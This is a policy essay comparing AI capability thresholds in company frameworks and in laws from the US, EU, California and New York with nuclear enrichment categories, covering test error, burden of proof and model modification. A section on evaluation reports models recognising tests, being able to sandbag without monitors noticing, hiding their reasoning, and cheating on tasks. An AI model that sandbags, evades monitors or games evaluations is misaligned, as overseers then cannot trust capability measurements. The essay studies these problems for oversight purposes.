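This lets a developer use a better safeguard than one listed three years earlier. It also makes the duty harder to enforce, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. The company thinks outside bodies should eventually judge the arguments. Until they do, it is much easier for a reader to check whether Anthropic has published an argument than whether the argument is good enough.

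Anthropic's promise to pause has narrowed too. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. It commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over competitors but cannot yet show that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has not matched. It says it may also pause in other circumstances.

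Google DeepMind's duties also depend on competitors. It may lower the recommended security for a model if comparable public models have weaker protection. Nuclear categories allow no such reduction, and a plant cannot guard its HEU less because another plant's security is poor. The two cases differ because a second stolen stock of uranium adds to what thieves already have, while a second stolen model may add little if anyone can already download an equally capable one. But when every developer reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. A drafter who allows the exception could limit it to capabilities that are already irreversibly public, so that a competitor's poor security would not be grounds for using it.

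#### A tier whose duties were unwritten

OpenAI's Critical tier contained no models until 2026. A model reaches the tier for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified the safeguards such a model would need, which the framework itself did not list.

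In March, OpenAI released its first general-purpose model with safeguards for the High tier in cybersecurity, described in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a model called Astra belonged in the Critical tier. It tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. By September 1, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did belong in the Critical tier.

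A reader of the framework might have expected a halt rather than a pause in some activities. The pause is consistent with the framework if the controls announced in August count as the missing specification. OpenAI's leadership decides whether they do, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee, so the company was defining its duty while judging whether it had met it.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported later in August that the company was revising the whole framework and that the new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead. A developer that learns of such a large overhead only after finishing a model has a strong incentive to dispute it. A law that creates a top tier could avoid the neglect that the NRC's Category II suffered by setting the minimum duties before any model reaches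 the tier and leaving only the technical details for later.

### "Meaningful" help and 20 percent

The companies' biological-weapons thresholds all depend on a word such as "meaningful", which seems weak compared with a percentage. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. Anthropic asks whether it can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Google DeepMind asks whether it gives people with low to medium resources enough "uplift", or added ability, to increase expected harm on a severe scale.

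These definitions are more exact than the adjectives in them, because each specifies who is being helped and the kind of harm. OpenAI also sets a fixed baseline, someone with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. If testers instead compared each new model with last year's, a series of small improvements could add up to a large one without any single model crossing the threshold.

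The amount of help that counts is unspecified. Suppose that, in a trial, 10 percent of novices complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task without AI and 18 percent complete it with a model's help. One evaluator could call the difference meaningful because the success rate nearly doubled, and another could dismiss it because most of the novices still failed. A drafter could settle this case by writing "an increase of at least five percentage points". But unlike a threshold of 20 percent enrichment, that figure would have a definite meaning only with a stated task, group of novices, time limit and baseline. Changing any of these could change whether the same model meets the threshold.

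The companies' experience with automated research shows that a numerical threshold still needs interpretation. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress. If progress normally multiplies a measure of effective scale by 9 in a year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81, which is two normal years' progress in one. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) had to clarify that it meant progress in AI itself, not the productivity of researchers. In July it revised the text again to say that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

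One test for OpenAI's Critical tier is whether AI produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Both companies are trying to detect AI that rapidly improves itself, but OpenAI looks for a fivefold acceleration and the other company for a twofold one. Because they measure from different baselines, an outsider cannot tell from these numbers alone which company is more cautious.

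OpenAI's two frameworks raise a further doubt about how it sets its capability lines. The voluntary framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal one includes a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Yet both use the same line for helping a novice with a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues recommend setting capability lines according to acceptable risk, and under that approach such a large change in the definition of harm would normally move the line. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping it the same, such as a belief that any successful attack of this kind could kill thousands, but the wording alone doesn't show what they are.

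A legislature that sets the amount in words rather than a number can still make the wording more precise. It can fix the baseline, publish examples of models on either side of the line, and name an outside body to decide disputed cases. It can also handle a vague line by placing a model in the higher tier when its tests are inconclusive.

### Deciding case by case without a published line

The US government has used a different method for the most capable models since June 2026, when a presidential order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes reports that officials finished the framework in early August and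 declined to make it public. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

In the meantime the government decided case by case. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new public model. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that it would initially offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this step to pressure from the administration. Lawfare and the Center for American Progress both conclude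 that the result is licensing in practice.

This approach lets officials consider a model's abilities, security and likely users together, without having to fit them into a table. Officials can also respond within days to a capability that no drafter foresaw, and they don't have to keep using a figure such as 10^26 FLOP after it is no longer informative.

An unpublished framework harms developers first. Kaplow's speeding driver at least knows that the law forbids unsafe speed, but a developer cannot read how officials apply the term "covered frontier model". It may not learn that they object until it has paid for the training run and announced the product. A smaller company has no figure to reassure it that it falls outside the framework. Competitors and the public cannot check whether officials treat similar models alike or favour companies with better political connections.

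An unpublished threshold may also be hard to defend in court. If judges treat a model's software or outputs as speech protected by the First Amendment, a licensing system would need clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and the government would have to justify each refusal. A court may also ask whether Congress gave any agency the power to license models. A "voluntary" scheme may avoid these questions as long as no company sues, and companies that depend on the government's goodwill have reason not to sue.

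Nuclear officials began without a figure too, and no one could apply the 1954 directive until Hafstad supplied one. The American AI framework may contain such a figure, but outsiders have not seen it and so cannot use it.

Officials can publish a threshold and keep their discretion, as the EU has done. An American statute could make the criteria for a covered model public, keep sensitive test details secret, set a deadline for each decision and require officials to give the developer their reasons. Officials could still stop a dangerous release that the thresholds did not cover, and the next developer could use the published rules to plan.

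## Testing a model that is close to a capability tier

A rough test is enough to tell which side of a capability threshold a model is on when the model is far from it, but near the threshold the test's error can be larger than the model's distance from it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on thresholds lists open questions for the field, including how to decide that a model has crossed a threshold.

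### Error in an assay and in a test score

Inspectors know roughly how wrong an enrichment measurement is likely to be. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the error that a typical plant laboratory or field inspector should be able to achieve with each method. The agency's analysts start from more than 30 years of records that pair inspectors' measurements with the values states declared, and outside experts review the results. For low-enriched uranium, a laboratory with a good mass spectrometer should have a standard error of about 0.14 percent of the reading. Gamma-ray instruments, which inspectors can use without taking a sample, have errors of roughly 2 to 7 percent.

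Measurement error matters for fuel enriched to 19.75 percent, which is just below the 20 percent threshold. Laboratory error at that level is less than 0.03 percentage points, and the gap to the threshold is about nine times as large, so one good assay is enough to classify the fuel. A field reading with a 3 percent relative error would be uncertain by about 0.6 percentage points, more than twice the gap. An inspector who needed to be sure would send a sample to a laboratory, and a second laboratory could repeat the measurement.

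The IAEA splits measurement error into a random part, which varies between measurements, and a systematic part, which shifts them all the same way. Averaging many measurements reduces only the random part. Capability tests have both kinds of error, but testers can calculate only the random part with much confidence, and the systematic part is often larger.

### A score of 46 out of 100

Suppose a model belongs in the upper tier if it can complete at least 50 percent of tasks of a certain kind. Testers give it 100 of these tasks, drawn at random, and it completes 46.

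The standard error of a success rate *p* measured on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here the standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54/100), or about 5 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 36 to 56 percent. The line is well inside that range, so the result does not show which tier the model is in. A model whose true success rate was exactly 50 percent would score 46 percent or lower about one time in four.

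More tasks would narrow the interval. The table assumes that the model keeps passing 46 percent of them.

| Tasks | 95 percent interval | Does it settle the tier? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 to 56 percent | No |
| 400 | 41 to 51 percent | No |
| 1,000 | 43 to 49 percent | Yes, the model is below the line |
| 2,500 | 44 to 48 percent | Yes, the model is below the line |

The interval falls entirely below 50 percent at about 600 tasks. Halving its width takes four times as many tasks, so the number needed rises quickly as a model's score approaches 50 percent. A model that scored 49 percent would need about 9,600. Real tests of dangerous capabilities are much smaller, partly because experts have to write the questions. The four tests that OpenAI used in 2026 for its High tier in biology had between 60 and 322 questions each.

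### What more tasks would not fix

The calculation treats the tasks as independent draws from all the work that matters. If the 100 tasks were really 20 groups of five near-copies, they would carry little more information than 20 tasks, and the interval would run from about 24 to 68 percent. Published intervals can also leave out part of the sampling error. In its 2025 report on ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use software, OpenAI warned that its intervals mainly captured chance variation between repeated attempts at the same problems and did not fully reflect differences between problems, so they could be too narrow for small tests.

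Poor elicitation is a systematic error, so running more tasks doesn't correct it. Suppose a better prompt, or software that lets the model check its work, would raise the success rate from 46 to 54 percent. Testers who ran 2,500 tasks without it would get a narrow interval around 46 percent. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks from AI, had a similar problem while testing ChatGPT agent. Partway through, the product apparently changed and began answering after one short step of reasoning instead of working through long chains of searches and code. Its scores on some of the questions then fell below those of o3, an older model.

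Refusals cause a similar problem. Developers train models not to answer dangerous questions, and a refusal lowers the score without showing that the model lacks the knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore gives two results for each biology test, one as scored and one that counts refusals as correct answers. OpenAI bases its thresholds on how well human experts did.

| Test | Questions | OpenAI's line | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
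|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31 percent | 55.8 percent | 63.1 percent |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54 percent | 41.4 percent | 45.4 percent |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80 percent | 63.3 percent | 90.0 percent |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 156 | 36.4 percent | 48.4 percent | 63.5 percent |

On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly. The sampling interval for that score runs from about 51 to 75 percent, entirely below the line. Counting refusals as correct raises the score to 54, which is above the line. OpenAI treats the higher figure as a conservative upper bound, since the model might have got some of the refused questions wrong. Testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained without the refusals, could show which figure is closer to the truth, but asking thousands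 more questions of the same kind would not. OpenAI used a helpful-only version in its tests for the Critical tier.

Scores can also be too high. Astra got 100 percent on a benchmark of 41 known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of them were in its training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different one. OpenAI built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. It also retired a protein-binding test for several reasons, including that some trial versions of the model had worked out part of the answer from a variable name in the test software.

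### Models that recognise a test or cheat on it

A uranium sample gives the same reading whether or not the measurement is part of an inspection, but a language model can detect from a task's wording or setting that the task is probably a test. In *OpenAI’s Astra System Card Confirms First Model to Reach Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*, Park reports that Apollo Research, a lab that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found signs of this in 41.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

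A model can recognise a test without sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on it. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without its monitors noticing when researchers pushed the model to evade them. The experiment gives no evidence that Astra sandbagged on its capability tests.

Testers look for sandbagging partly by reading the reasoning a model writes down before it answers, and this method is becoming less reliable. AISI found that Astra was much better than its predecessor at reasoning without writing it down, and at controlling what it did write. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors. If models increasingly recognize tests without writing that down, counts of test awareness based on written reasoning will be too low.

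Cheating can leave testers with hardly any usable measurements. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to estimate how long a software task, in human working time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. After discarding the attempts in which the model cheated, METR had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Its estimate was 71 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider the figure robust. It still concluded, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical tier for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but METR reached it by judging how unusual the model was rather than by comparing a measurement with a threshold.

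### Choosing which error to risk

The rule needs a default for results that don't show which tier a model belongs in. In the example with a line at 50 percent, the rule could put a model in the upper tier unless there is proof that it is below the line, put it there only if there is proof that it is above, or go by the score alone. The table gives the lowest score that would put a model in the upper tier under each option, taking "proof" to mean a 95 percent interval that excludes the line.

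| Rule | With 100 tasks | With 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Upper tier unless tests show the model is below the line | 41 | 470 |
| The score alone decides | 50 | 500 |
| Lower tier unless tests show the model is above the line | 60 | 531 |

The model that passed 46 tasks enters the upper tier only under the first rule. With 100 tasks, a model whose true success rate was exactly 50 percent would miss the upper tier about 3 percent of the time under the first rule and about 97 percent of the time under the last. But the first rule's caution also means that a model with a true rate of 35 percent, well below the threshold, would be placed in the upper tier roughly one time in eight.

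The burden of proof also changes what a developer gains from testing. A developer that has to show its model is below the line benefits from a larger test, because a safe model is then less likely to fail by chance. If a regulator has to show that the model is above the line, a small, noisy test favors the developer. But when the burden is on the developer, it can clear a model by making little effort to elicit its abilities. A drafter who adopts that rule would need to set a minimum standard of elicitation or have an outside body run the tests.

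*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, with "adequate margins of safety", and says developers should have to make the case that a model is safe. The margin has to cover more than sampling error, because determined users may get more out of a model than testers do. If experience suggested a difference of 8 percentage points, the trigger in the 100-task example would drop from 41 to about 33. No formula gives the 8 points, so someone has to choose and defend that figure.

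### How developers have placed real models

In 2025, Anthropic's policy required the company to apply stronger protections to a model unless it had determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" a capability threshold. In May that year, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections without having decided whether the model needed them.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold for help with weapons not to need stronger protections, but had improved on some related tasks. Anthropic therefore decided in advance to give its next most advanced model those protections, so that they would be ready before they were needed and staff could start improving them. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some tests, and some outside testers reported that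 it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. Anthropic noted that a model's status takes longer to determine as it nears a threshold, and reserved the right to withdraw the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, again without "definitive evidence" that it met the definition. On 350 virology questions, the model did no better than earlier models. On 108 questions about laboratory protocols, it had the best score yet, but still below the median expert's 42 percent. SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, and it answered four, while o3 had averaged 1.5. Experts who spent several hours with the model thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but they also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced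 person back by months.

OpenAI's main reason was that its earlier models had already been close to the tier. Each recent improvement might look minor, but several together could move a model into it. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who was not sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but who thought releasing it without the safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

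In February 2026 OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that tier.

The three judgments on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 rested on very different amounts of evidence. In biology, the model passed the High-tier threshold on three of four tests when refusals were counted as correct. OpenAI thought two of those three tests might be saturated, meaning that models now score too well to be distinguished by the test. It called its placement of the model precautionary and said that laboratory studies with human participants might change it.

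OpenAI placed Astra below High in AI self-improvement. One test asked it to find 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, and it solved 32, or 78 percent. OpenAI reported this score as below its threshold. With so few tasks, each bug counts for 2.4 points, and the sampling interval runs from the mid-60s to the high 80s. A strict "cannot rule out" rule would compare the threshold with the top of that range. OpenAI also had four other tests, but none of them removes the uncertainty in this one.

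Cybersecurity was the case in which further testing resolved the doubt. OpenAI's August 7 announcement relied on preliminary tests and expert assessments. By September 1, when OpenAI confirmed the Critical placement, it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

The strongest new evidence came from laboratory tests in which Astra attacked widely used software. Experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into a web browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

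A success of this kind shows directly that a model has a capability, but repeated failures don't fully establish that it lacks one. The definition still left room for judgment, because it refers to "many" hardened systems. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of tests used different targets, so both findings can be correct.

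### Whether precaution empties a tier of meaning

Critics can object that people soon learn very little from a tier for models that *might* be dangerous. The GPT-5.3-Codex decision supports this objection. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* had placed the previous version below High in cybersecurity. Yet *Model Evaluation*, from Irregular, found the new model "materially similar" to its predecessors, and the model completed none of Irregular's long attack scenarios from start to finish. AI Lab Watch's review *ChatGPT Agent* likewise found that the agent scored much like o3 on OpenAI's tests. By July 2026, all three models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), even the cheapest, were in the High tier for both biology and cybersecurity.

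The wording can also confuse readers. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had.

Supporters reply that a tier exists mainly to trigger safeguards, and that it can do this even when no one is certain a model has reached it. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT agent to other developers for this reason. A precautionary rule also need not apply to every model. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 but left Sonnet 4 under the ordinary protections because it found that the model's more modest gains did not approach the threshold.

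The reply works for the developer's own safeguards but not for a tier's other use, persuading others to act. Anthropic conceded this in February 2026. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to put to governments and competitors, but found that its uncertainty made "a weak external case". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

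A drafter can preserve some of the lost information by recording two statuses within a tier, "shown to have reached it" and "not shown to be below it", with the same duties for both. The rule could also state what evidence would move a model out of the second status and set a deadline for the developer to report progress. Without a deadline, a provisional status can last longer than the model it was meant for. In cybersecurity, Astra moved from the second status to the first in 25 days. In biology, OpenAI still described its High placements as precautionary more than a year after ChatGPT agent.

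## Counting dilution, copying and later modification

A tier placement describes uranium or an AI model as it was when measured, and either can change afterwards. A plant can dilute highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy the model, train it further or give it better tools. A drafter has to decide which of these changes should move an item to another tier, and who is then responsible for the duties.

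### Diluting weapons uranium into reactor fuel

In 1991 Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that Moscow dilute its surplus weapons uranium and sell it as fuel for power plants. Under an agreement of February 1993, Russia agreed to convert 500 metric tons of HEU into LEU over 20 years, a process called down-blending, and the United States agreed to buy the LEU. The down-blending continued until 2013.

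Pavlov and Rybachenkov, in *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal*, argue that the deal suited both sides because Western experts doubted that the Soviet arsenal was secure after the country broke up, and the Russian nuclear industry badly needed money. They estimate that the deal may have earned Russia as much as $17 billion and supplied about half the fuel that American nuclear plants used. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013) measures enrichment services instead, and credits the programme with about one-third of those needed. The last shipment reached Baltimore in December 2013. In *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Caitlin Hayden*, Hayden (2013) called the programme one of the most successful of its kind in American history, speaking for the White House.

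American monitors could follow the change of grade as it happened by recording how much uranium entered and left the blending equipment and how enriched it was. They first did this by visiting the Russian plants and later used remote instruments. Oversight continued after dilution. Thomas (2013) wrote in *Update on HEU Downblending in Russia* that it would last at American sites until all the diluted uranium had left them, and expected shipments to fuel makers to run into 2015.

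Diluting a batch of HEU leaves none of the original HEU, although all its U-235 is still there, spread through far more uranium. Pavlov and Rybachenkov, one of whom defended the deal before the Russian parliament in 1999, call the result "irreversible". That slightly overstates it, because a country with enrichment plants could enrich the LEU again, and four such plants took part in the programme. Reversal was unrealistic mainly because Russia shipped the fuel abroad and American reactors burned it. Even a country that kept its LEU would need an enrichment plant to reverse the dilution, and inspectors can watch such a plant.

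The contract also set the price in an unusual way: it reflected the work it would have taken to make the fuel from scratch. Buyers of enriched uranium normally pay separately for the natural uranium and for the work of enriching it. The American buyer paid for this fuel in the same way, although nobody had made it by enriching natural uranium to reactor grade. An AI law could in principle count a model's compute like this, by estimating the compute needed to reproduce the model rather than adding up what its developer used.

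### Changes that training compute does not record

Copying a model does not change its training compute. But more copies can increase the danger, because each one can attempt an attack that would rarely succeed on a single try.

California's act deals with copying mainly through the developer's security. Large frontier developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft. But according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Inspectors treat missing HEU as serious even if no one has been hurt. Waiting for an injury makes even less sense with a model, since the thief can make more copies in the meantime.

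Distillation is more like dilution in that it yields a smaller model with a smaller number attached, but the larger model still exists, and the smaller one may keep the ability that the threshold was meant to cover. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026, says that distillation and several compression methods produce smaller models that inherit much of the larger one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. It gives no figure for how much they inherit. A drafter would need a figure for each dangerous ability, because a small model could match its teacher in ordinary conversation and fall well short of it in virology, or the other way round.

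Other changes make a system more capable without producing a new model. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) lists several that companies commonly make, such as connecting a model to a database of documents or giving it standing instructions and tools. These changes add no training compute. Letting the model work for longer adds none either, and it took models up to 59 percent further through AISI's simulated cyberattack. The Center for Data Innovation notes that reasoning models use much of their compute when they answer queries.

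Endal and colleagues describe one such business, Unique AI, a Swiss company that builds AI agents for banks and insurers on top of models from OpenAI. It links prompts together and lets the agents search documents and databases, but it doesn't alter the underlying model. After taking legal advice, it concluded that the EU's duties for model providers stayed with the companies that made the models. That result is sensible for software that helps a bank with its research, but the same reasoning would apply to a system that coordinated hundreds of agents on a much more dangerous task, because the law's count would not change there either.

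A model's effective grade can rise when someone finds a better way to use it, whereas uranium's U-235 content does not depend on how it is used. This can happen on any computer able to run the model, and no inspector monitors all of those computers.

### California's running total

California's definition of a frontier model includes the compute for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, and later uses another 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train it to reason. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so it is now a frontier model. If only the first run counted, the company could keep improving the model indefinitely without crossing the threshold.

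The company therefore has to keep a running total for as long as it trains the model. If it plans both stages at the start, the act covers it from then on, because a frontier developer includes a company that "intends to use" enough compute. If it decides on the second stage only after release, the act covers it from that decision. Once covered, it must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The act leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial.

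The rule becomes harder to apply when a second company does the later training. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, Lawfare, 2025) raises this problem for firms that build on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its example is Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the original training counts towards the total, and Airbnb fine-tunes a large enough Qwen model for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer. Airbnb might not know this, because Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it had used.

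But if the original training does not count, Curl warns that companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, could fine-tune an open model and offer something close to the frontier with little oversight. He proposes counting all the compute but limiting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb, though he admits it would create new ambiguities.

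The act's definition of a frontier developer, which Curl does not discuss, bears on his question. It covers a person who has trained or begun training a frontier model, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to meet the threshold. The most natural reading is that the company's own computing has to exceed 10^26 FLOP. Airbnb would use far less than that to fine-tune a customer-service model. This reading is not certain, because the clause refers back to the definition of a frontier model, which counts the computing used in the original training run.

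This reading spares Airbnb but leaves a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and releases the weights, and an unrelated company trains it further with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The result is a frontier model, but neither company used more than 10^26 FLOP, so the model has no frontier developer. The act puts its duties on developers, so nobody would have to publish a transparency report for the model or report a safety incident.

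The California Department of Technology could address this in its first report. It can only recommend changes to the definition, although Curl writes that it can update the definition itself. A small amendment would be enough to make a company that releases a modified model responsible for it if the combined compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP and the company's own share exceeds a stated minimum. The minimum would exempt Airbnb, but a company that had added a fifth of the compute would have to file its own report.

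### The EU's one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set such a minimum. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, about 1 percent of pre-training compute according to Heim and Koessler.

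The Commission wanted few modifiers to count as providers. Its General FAQ says that this happens "only in exceptional circumstances". Those that do count must document only their modification and the data they used. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the EU presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on all the upper-tier duties, including notification.

The test applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the final guidelines with the earlier draft, notes that the final text made this explicit. The Commission treats anything the original provider does to its model after the start of the main training run, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider's duties continue throughout, and if the model began below 10^25 FLOP, the provider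 must monitor whether later training takes it above that figure. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's own service, officials decide case by case which of the two has modified it, taking into account who controls the weights.

A relative threshold accounts for model size. Training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data, so a fixed threshold would catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. But a relative threshold also allows more modification as the model's original training compute grows. An outsider could add nearly 10^26 FLOP to a model trained with 3 × 10^26 and stay below a third, although a new general-purpose model trained with that much added compute would be well above the EU's line for systemic risk.

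The modifier also needs to know how much compute was used to train the original model. If the provider has not disclosed the figure and the modifier cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The substitute can be far stricter than the ordinary rule. A company modifying a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP could use up to about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP without taking on extra duties if it knew the original figure, but only a twentieth of that if it didn't.

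Endal and colleagues, who work in legal compliance, make the more basic objection that some changes take little compute but still alter a model's risks considerably. Fine-tuning away a model's guardrails is one example. The guidelines leave some room for this, because the one-third figure is only "indicative" and the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A regulator could therefore act against a dangerous modification that took little compute, but a company can't rely on the figure alone to work out its position in advance.

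Under the EU's rules, a model can also pass the compute threshold for systemic risk without anyone being responsible for it. Suppose the original provider used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold of 10^25, and an outsider adds 2 × 10^24. The total passes the threshold, but the outsider has used less than a third of the original compute and so does not count as a provider under the indicative figure. Several companies modifying a model in turn could together add far more while each stays below a third.

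#### What goes into the total

For the systemic-risk threshold, the Commission's general rule is that developers count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. A developer that generates 100 training examples with an AI model, keeps the best 10 and does not publish them has to count the compute used to generate all 100. A developer that merges the weights of existing models has to count the compute used to train each one. Developers can leave out compute spent on safety tests, failed experiments and generating publicly available data. California's definition does not mention compute spent on generating data, so the same model can have different compute totals under the two sets of rules.

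The guidelines let providers estimate the total to within 30 percent. This is reasonable when a company has to give a figure before training starts, but it limits how precisely anyone can count later changes. A model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP might have taken 1.17 × 10^25, which is already over the threshold before any modification. An additional 5 or 10 percent of training would be smaller than the permitted error. Monitors of the Russian uranium could check inputs against outputs, whereas a regulator often has only two compute estimates to add together.

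### New York's dropped distillation clause

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that distils a model must count the compute it used to generate private training data with the larger model, but not the compute used to train the larger model. If a provider distils its own model, the result might still count as part of the original model's lifecycle and keep its status. The guidelines mention distillation when explaining why they define "model" broadly, but do not say how far that definition extends.

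New York briefly chose the opposite rule. Under its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, a model could qualify as a frontier model in two ways. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it could be trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or produced by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. The bill published by the New York State Senate defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

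Under this clause, a model could qualify as a frontier model because it was distilled from one, and a model distilled from that model could then qualify too. The condition about similar capabilities kept the clause from covering every small program trained on a few answers from a chatbot. But it brought back the difficulty that a compute threshold is supposed to avoid, because someone would have had to test both models and decide whether their capabilities were similar enough.

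The clause would have reached fewer companies than it seemed to. The act's duties applied only to "large developers", defined as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a single model would have had a frontier model but no duties under the act. The clause would have most affected large laboratories, by covering the smaller models they make from their own big ones. The definition also covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples of correct output, so it might have missed other ways of using one model to train another.

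New York dropped the clause on March 27, 2026, along with both cost floors. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new definition as nearly identical to California's, so developers will have essentially one definition for two large states. The new definition counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards 10^26 operations and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The dropped clause was the law's only provision for capability that passes from one model to another, and neither state now has one.

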